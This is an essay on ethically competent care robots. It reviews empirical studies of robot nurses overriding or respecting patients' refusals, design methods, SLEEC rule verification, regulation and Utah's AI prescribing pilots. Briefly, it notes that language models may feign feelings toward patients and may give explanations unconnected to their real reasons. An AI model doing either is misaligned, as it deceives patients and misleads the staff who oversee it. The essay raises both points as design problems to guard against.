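Three years before the critique, van Wynsberghe had helped develop a less sweeping approach. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) argue that whether people may delegate an activity to a robot depends on the nature of the activity. An activity is goal-directed if its main point lies outside it, as with surgery, which succeeds if the patient gets well. It is practice-oriented if the point lies mostly in doing it, as with an evening among friends. Most care combines the two, and they think a robot may take over the goal-directed part as long as it doesn't also take over the rest.

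They illustrate this with urine samples on a children's cancer ward, where nurses collect urine to test for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. A hypothetical robot called the "wee-bot" drives to the child's room and waits for the nurse to confirm that she is there. It then takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, without touching the child, and brings it to the nurse. She decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it analyse the sample itself. The nurse still sees the child and is responsible for the result, but she no longer handles the urine.

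Lifting is harder to divide. One patient may see it as just a way of getting to the toilet and prefer a machine that lets her go without another person's help. Another may value the eye contact and reassurance, and the nurse can check how well she responds during the lift. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate, so a competent person at home should normally be able to choose. A nursing home can't accommodate every preference, and nobody anywhere should be able to have a robot drop them from a balcony. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add that patients won't really have a choice if nursing homes buy robots and then stop paying for enough staff to lift those who want a person.

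For the refused antibiotic, this suggests that the robot could bring the tablet and record whether the patient took it, while a nurse discusses the refusal with her, partly so that somebody listens to her reasons. This division of labour is attractive if a nurse is nearby. But the robot has to notice when its part is over. If the patient says "maybe later", it must decide whether to fetch the nurse or come back in an hour, and either choice involves some judgement about what she meant.

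### Nurses ordered to use force

The philosophers mostly argue about what robots should do, while *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, examines how people react when a robot nurse does something drastic. In the first study, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish care homes. The residents heard a story in which a robot forcibly medicates a patient, and most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

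When the interviewer asked the residents to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought this would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Many found it less frightening, because the patient could ask the nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. About two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for what the robot did.

In the four experiments that followed, participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor orders a nurse to make sure that a patient takes a drug because the patient might otherwise be in danger. According to the nurse's own information, the drug isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either forces the drug on the patient or respects the patient's refusal. Participants rated the nurse on ten items, such as whether the actions were morally right or inhumane, and the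 researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

In every experiment, the robot scored lower than the human for using force, but never for respecting the refusal. The table shows how many points lower it scored for using force. The last column gives partial η², which measures how much of the variation in scores is explained by the robot's extra penalty for force once the other factors are set aside.

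| Study | Participants | What else the researchers varied | Robot's penalty for force, in points | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 (competent), 0.68 (incompetent) | 0.02 |
| 4 | 267 library visitors | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 (lived), 0.70 (died) | 0.03 |
| 5 | 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.7 | 0.06 |

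(For the fifth study, Laakasuo and colleagues report a difference of 1.44, but their test statistic fits a gap about half that size. The larger figure probably adds together the results for the two kinds of doctor.)

The penalty was small but appeared every time. Participants also generally preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the refusal. However, they slightly preferred the incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor, perhaps because they didn't trust her to overrule one. In the fifth study, participants approved of disobedience most when a robot disobeyed an AI doctor.

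The experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that people prefer robots "capable of disobeying orders in favour of abstract moral principles". A robot physically unable to force the drug on the patient would also have left the patient alone, and participants might have liked it just as much. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could therefore read the results as support for a safety feature. The nurse in the story also had reason to think the drug unnecessary, so participants may have disliked the force partly because it was pointless, and not only because it violated the patient's autonomy.

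### Insisting without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story to remove the use of force. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a patient with no cognitive problems who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A nurse called Lena, who is human in some versions and a robot in others, explains either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the patient's decision or tells her she will have to take the medicine.

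Participants again preferred respect for the patient's decision, with an average moral acceptance of 5.16 out of 7, compared with 4.54 for insisting (partial η² = 0.08). But this time acceptance did not differ significantly between the human and robot versions of Lena, whichever decision she made. People may object more to a machine using force than to one being stubborn. The two teams also recruited their participants in different countries and in different ways, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the different results. The clearest difference between human and robot was in moral responsibility, which participants rated at 4.44 for the human and 3.30 for the robot (partial η² = 0.12).

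The results for trust count against the expectation that moral robots will win public confidence. Participants found Lena much warmer when she respected the refusal (4.88 vs. 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 vs. 5.14) and slightly less trustworthy (5.11 vs. 5.37). The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when she had talked about the benefits of the medicine. According to Soares and colleagues, Laakasuo's team had found that trust didn't depend on whether the nurse respected the refusal.

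Neither team compared a robot that reasons morally with one that doesn't, so these results don't refute the argument from public trust. But they show that people can approve of a decision without trusting the nurse more for making it. A little paternalism might even help a company make its robot seem trustworthy, which is a good reason not to base the robot's treatment of refusals on trust ratings.

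### What caregivers said in 2026

Healthcare workers have a better idea of what they would be handing over. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann et al., 2026) surveyed 298 of them, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched short videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs, or supported walking as an exoskeleton.

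Participants rated the robots highly on a seven-point scale of ethical judgement, which included items on fairness and cultural acceptability, with average scores from 5.8 to 6.5. The exoskeleton scored highest and the robots for beds and vital signs lowest, but the type of robot accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Intention to use the robots was much lower, at 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States and 3.5 to 3.8 in Mexico and Chile, where participants often mentioned cost and unequal access.

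None of the descriptions mentioned moral reasoning, so caregivers can evidently find a robot ethically acceptable without it. That supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins, at least for robots with jobs like these. Participants asked for human oversight and clarity about who would answer for an accident. One wanted to know who takes the blame if a robot delivers the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Another pointed out that a lifting robot wouldn't save much time if somebody had to stand and watch it.

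Many participants thought a robot could protect a patient's dignity during a transfer, when being handled by a person can be embarrassing. They had more doubts about robots measuring vital signs, because nurses might lose the skill and patients might lose a moment of company. Their preferences therefore didn't depend only on whether a robot touches patients. Participants in both groups were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the robot is and become frightened. On these wards, it can also be especially hard to tell what a refusal means.

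### Approval and competence

Londoño and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged robots they had never worked with. The same is true of the people who read about Lena. A hospital can still learn from such judgements which tasks its staff and patients would resist handing over, and what reassurance they would want first. This matters because a patient who fears the robot may refuse the tablet for that reason alone.

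These experiments can't show that a robot is competent, because the researchers wrote the robot's behaviour into the story. They didn't test whether a real machine would notice that a patient was confused or that the box contained the wrong leaflet. In Laakasuo and colleagues' third study, participants learned about the nurse's competence from a short description of her work and her colleagues' opinions. This description had a much larger effect (partial η² = 0.20) than the robot's extra penalty for force. An advertisement could describe an incompetent robot in the same way.

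The fourth study gives another reason for caution. Participants gave the nurse lower scores if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, even though the nurse had made the same decision with the same information and the story didn't connect the death with anything the nurse had done. If an unrelated death lowers the ratings, they partly measure something other than how well the nurse decided.

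Ordinary people's expectations only help to specify what a robot should be able to do, and someone still has to check whether it can do it. This holds even if, as Malle and Scheutz might object, their account of moral competence comes from those expectations. The Finnish residents, for instance, wanted a nurse who could explain an order. A 73-year-old woman said a human nurse could at least go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

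## What the concept requires of a design

A care robot could go back to the doctor too, but only if its designers had given it a way to notice that an order might be mistaken, someone to ask, and something to do while it waits. The definitions of moral competence and responsiveness imply that a robot needs several such abilities. Engineers can build most of them with existing methods, though testing them is often harder than building them.

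### Seven requirements for a medication round

The table lists what a robot would need to take over part of a hospital's evening medication round, including the first conversation with a patient who refuses a tablet.

| Requirement | Concept behind it | A way to build it | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect morally relevant facts | Competence as acting on relevant considerations | List the facts that should change each decision, and where the robot gets each one | An actor refuses in the same words while testers change one fact in the room |
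| Ask when information is missing | Receptivity to reasons | Store "unknown" separately from "no" | Withhold a decisive fact and see whether the robot asks |
| Represent norms for a stated setting | A system of norms | Write rules with exceptions, together with patients and staff | Search the rules for conflicts by computer |
| Adjust to the patient's reaction | Responsiveness in care | Keep a task open until the patient has what she needs | Have the robot deliver a bottle that the patient can't open |
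| Explain a decision | Moral communication | Log the facts and rules that settled it | Change the fact the robot cites and see whether its decision changes |
| Hand over to a named person | Accountability, which the robot lacks | Give it a rota, a deadline for replies and a substitute | Run a night drill in which the nurse on the rota doesn't answer |
| Not feign feelings | The objection to care that depends on a delusion | Bar claims such as "I missed you" | Read transcripts, and ask patients what they think the robot feels |

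When a patient refuses a drug, the list of relevant facts might include whether she understands the drug, whether anyone is pressuring her, how dangerous a missed dose is, and what has changed since she last decided. The designer writes down a source for each fact. The source will often be a record rather than a camera, because her chart is a more reliable way than her face to learn that she started a new sleeping pill yesterday. If the robot has no source for whether anyone is pressuring her, it shouldn't accept a refusal on its own while her husband is sitting by the bed.

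Storing "unknown" separately matters because software often records a fact as true or false, and "false" then covers both "no" and "nobody checked". A robot with the entry "confused: false" may accept a refusal from a patient whom nobody has assessed since noon. When a fact is unknown, a sensible rule is for the robot to ask about it only if some possible answer would change what it does next. If the tablet is a vitamin, the robot will accept the refusal in any case, so it doesn't need to check whether the patient is confused.

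When the robot hands over to staff, it should contact one nurse by name, wait for a reply, and try the next person if none comes, because everyone on a ward can ignore a message sent to the whole ward. It should pass on what the patient said and which facts it couldn't establish, and tell the patient whom it has called. If a nurse dismisses a message, the robot shouldn't learn to send fewer, unless someone has decided which kinds of report it may drop.

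A ban on feigned feelings doesn't require a cold voice. The robot can gently tell a patient that a nurse is coming, but it shouldn't say that it has been worried about the patient, as a language model readily might.

The hospital should also check the parts together, by changing the doctor's order and seeing whether the robot's actions, explanations and handover all follow.

### Van Wynsberghe's method, applied to lifting

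These requirements don't settle which parts of a job the robot should do. Care-centred value-sensitive design, a method by the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, starts with that question. In value-sensitive design, designers of computer systems consider ethical and social values throughout their work, but the general method doesn't specify which values. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), van Wynsberghe takes them from Tronto's care ethics: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She is concerned with the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not of the robot, so a hoist with no software could do well by her standards.

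The method describes each case by five components: the context, the care practice, the people and machines involved, the type of robot (assistive, enabling or replacement), and how the four values show up in the practice. It then has six steps. For a lifting robot in a nursing home, they might go as follows:

1. Collect data on the practice without the robot. A researcher watches how aides lift residents and reads the relevant literature.
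2. Analyse the values and roles in that practice as it really is. An aide may slow down when she feels a resident tense up, which is responsive. She may also lift alone because her colleague is busy, which is bad for her back and risky for the resident.
3. Describe the robot's capabilities and appearance. The humanoid that Miller and colleagues tested would already fail here on competence, because it can't bear the weight of most adults. Suppose the home is considering a stronger machine.
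4. Describe the same practice with the robot in it, with a separate scenario for each prototype. In one scenario, the robot lifts residents alone while the aide sees to someone else. In another, it bears the weight while she stands facing the resident with a stop button.
5. Compare the scenarios. Both spare the aide's back. When the robot works alone, though, nobody talks to the resident or notices that she has gone pale.
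6. Make recommendations. The robot might wait for the aide's confirmation before it lifts, and stop if its sensors register that the resident has stiffened.

Designers who first watch carers lift patients can discover benefits that a specification for lifting would omit. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe point out that patients learn to trust a carer while she lifts them, and that this trust later helps them to be honest about their symptoms and take their medication. If a hospital automated every lift, more patients might therefore refuse their medication, though nobody seems to have measured this.

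Van Wynsberghe restricts the method to practices that respond to a need and in which the person cared for takes part intentionally. Read strictly, this excludes turning an unconscious patient, who can't intend anything. That seems a mistake, since such a patient especially depends on a carer who checks how her body has responded.

The method has also been little used in practice. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, no known empirical study had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, then tried it at a robotics company, on software that steers a wheeled robot around people in corridors. Landuyt found that the method goes straight from describing a robot to evaluating it in use, and omits the months of programming in between. The programming matters because standard navigation software minimises travel time unless someone changes it, so the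 robot may favour speed over politeness without anyone choosing this. In 19 interviews, engineers and caregivers also showed that they understood the care values differently. When 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared versions of the robot's behaviour, they judged the same behaviour differently depending on the care setting. A lifting robot that works well in a hospital would therefore need a new evaluation before a nursing home used it.

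Observation doesn't settle every conflict either. A resident may want privacy during a lift while the aide wants to see how steady she is. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* suggests that van Wynsberghe assumes the four values and enough detail about the context will resolve any conflict between values. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) would add autonomy and vulnerability as guiding principles, but these also conflict here, so the home still has to decide, preferably by asking the resident.

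### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

Once a home has decided what its robot will do, someone has to write the norms in a form that a machine can follow, such as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules determine how a robot responds to particular circumstances, not its overall goals. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) includes a rule for a healthcare robot whose user tells it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

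If "A unless B" means "A or B", a rule with two exceptions can be read in two ways: either exception excuses the robot from opening the curtains, or both are needed. Nesting the exceptions avoids this ambiguity because each one changes the response before it. With nested exceptions, the robot opens the curtains if the user is both undressed and highly distressed. That may not be the right response, since a nurse would probably fetch a dressing gown first.

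*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate such rules into logic that widely available software can process, and adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full process. Developers specify what the robot can sense and do, agree on rules with users, lawyers, ethicists and others, check the rules against each other, build them into the robot, and verify that it obeys them. If they can't complete a stage, they cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good result.

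Their example is a wheeled robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Three of its rules are, in plain words:

- At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- If the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- If someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they don't agree to it, in which case don't call within 4 minutes.

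To find conflicts, software translates the rules into a mathematical description of events and time. It then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which no robot could obey two of the rules at once. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The alarm rule requires a call by the third minute, but the rule about falls forbids one until the fourth. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their list of rules and three in their discussion, but the conflict arises either way.)

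One proposed repair is to shorten the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but the rule then protects a lucid person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Designers could instead keep the longer ban and add an exception for smoke. Both repairs would pass the check, so designers can't use the software to choose between them.

Another program checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. It found that the robot could never call for help when the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to a call. The rule had treated silence as refusal, the same mistake as storing "nobody checked" as "no". In the repaired version, the ban applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a new way to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether an answer comes. The program found the problem only because someone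 had specified that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person. The repaired rule would still accept a refusal from someone dazed by a blow to the head.

Finally, software can verify a model of the robot's control system. In one design, engineers had accidentally ranked finishing the current task above responding to emergencies. The verification tool produced a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and didn't call for help until more than four minutes later. Verification directly tests whether norms reach the planner, which was the weakness of the robot on the cancer ward. But it takes the event "human on floor" as given, so it doesn't establish that the robot's camera will recognise a woman lying half under a table.

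### What standards and law demand

Calinescu and colleagues start with existing standards and laws as a source for rules like these. Several apply to care robots, but none of them requires moral competence.

BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, comes closest to the subject. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on a robot, much as they already look for sharp edges, and reduce the risks. Its recommendations aren't binding. IEEE 7000, a voluntary international standard from 2021, describes how an organisation can identify the values of people affected by a system, turn them into requirements and trace those through the design. The related IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. Under these standards the organisation does the ethical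 work, so a company could follow IEEE 7000 carefully and conclude that its robot should make no moral decisions.

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots and machines that physically assist or carry people. It doesn't cover robots that are medical devices, and ISO has since worked on a revision for service robots more generally. One clause requires manufacturers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing an unacceptable risk of harm, but a robot that humiliates a patient without injuring her could probably still comply.

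The EU AI Act is binding and has been in force since August 2024. It treats AI as high-risk if, for example, the AI is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The provider must then manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and documentation, and design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in such products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices. On either timetable, the duties did not yet bind manufacturers of such products in December 2026. The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This supports part of the requirement about feigned feelings, but it does not stop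 a robot from telling a patient that it missed them after disclosing that it is an AI.

Whether the law treats a robot as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it for. A robot that reminds people about lunch is probably not a medical device, but the same robot may become one if its maker sells it for monitoring heart failure. EU law then requires clinical evidence, risk management, and benefits that outweigh the risks. US law can require the Food and Drug Administration to review a device before it goes on sale.

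These requirements amount to safety, transparency, oversight and a careful process. A device that calls the doctor after every third refusal could meet them. The law can still cover particular moral failures, but only after someone has identified them as risks. For example, if a manufacturer knows that its robot accepts refusals from patients who have misread a leaflet, it must address the problem as part of risk management. Calinescu and colleagues note, however, that high-level principles give little help with applying them to a particular machine.

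### Loosening supervision in Utah

Oversight can change as a system builds up a record. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. No robot is involved, and the software handles only a narrow task. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

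| Stage | What the software does | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | Proposes a prescription | Approves each one before the patient gets it |
| 500 patients | Issues prescriptions by itself | Reviews them afterwards, every day |
| Until October 2027 | Issues prescriptions by itself | Reviews a sample every week |

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. The disagreements matter more than that percentage, though it sounds reassuring for acne. If, to use an invented figure, one patient in 200 has a condition that makes the treatment seriously wrong, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. The next 500 would almost certainly include someone who does, but by then the physician sees the prescription only after the software has issued it.

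Utah's earlier pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, sets supervision by drug class. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class, then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the software must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review at any time. Despite these safeguards, the state's medical licensing board recommended in April 2026 that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

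Utah's contract with Nolla Health deals with responsibility more clearly than most proposals for care robots. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the software's outputs cause. The agreement also states that it isn't an endorsement. It can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needed federal review.

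A hospital could introduce its medication robot in similar stages, but it should take each kind of decision through them separately, as the Doctronic pilot does with each drug class. If the robot handles a hundred refusals of vitamins well, that is little evidence of how it will handle refusals of heart drugs. Supervision should also tighten again after a software update, or when the robot moves to a ward with different patients. Reviewers also need to look at cases in which the robot did nothing, because a sample of its reports would miss any refusal it failed to report, just as a sample of prescriptions misses patients whom the software wrongly turned away.

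### Requirements that conflict

Even a well-supervised robot can't always meet all seven requirements at once. Suppose a daughter visits her mother and asks why the robot has called the doctor. It called because the mother refused an antibiotic, but she hasn't told her daughter about the infection. The robot could keep a full record for the nurse and tell the daughter that it doesn't discuss patients' care with visitors. It would have to give every visitor this answer, even when nothing is wrong, because otherwise the daughter could infer from it that something is. The Utah agreement treats data similarly, letting the company share a patient's information with people the patient chooses if the patient explicitly consents.

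Detecting relevant facts can also mean watching someone who doesn't want to be watched, and asking questions can turn into nagging. A value profile that the patient can override helps with both, because some people would rather answer questions than have a camera in the room. Honesty about the robot's feelings can conflict with the patient's comfort. A man with dementia may ask the robot every evening whether it loves him, and correcting him could upset him afresh each time. The robot could answer truthfully that his son is coming on Sunday, but this avoids the question, and his family might reasonably disagree about whether it deceives him.

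Learning makes verification harder because a robot that adjusts to its patient changes after engineers have checked it. Calinescu and colleagues list maintaining formal guarantees during such changes as an unsolved problem. A hospital could let the robot learn when to offer tea but fix its rule for reporting a refusal in advance. This keeps the guarantee where it matters most, but the robot then can't learn that a particular patient always says no before she says yes.

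### What no present method can verify

Formal checking can prove that a set of rules contains no conflicts of the kinds it looks for, and that a model of the robot obeys the rules. It can't prove that the rules are complete, and neither can contrast tests. Calinescu and colleagues cite Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they have no criterion for when a set of rules is sufficient.

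No method can verify that a robot's categories always match the world. Testers can measure how often its estimate of confusion agrees with a doctor's, but high average agreement doesn't guarantee a correct estimate for a patient who hides her confusion well. Consent is also difficult, because a patient's agreement to night-time checks may last for weeks while the robot updates its picture of the room several times a second, and nothing in the sensor data shows when the agreement has lapsed. A designer can set a date for asking again, but has to guess how long the patient's agreement will last.

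Explanations are the hardest requirement for robots that run on language models, because the reason a model gives may have had no influence on what it did. Changing the fact that the model cited and repeating the case will expose some false explanations, but passing this test in 50 cases doesn't prove that the next explanation is true. Until someone finds a better method, a nurse who reads in a robot's explanation that a patient understood the drug should still ask the patient what she thinks it is for.
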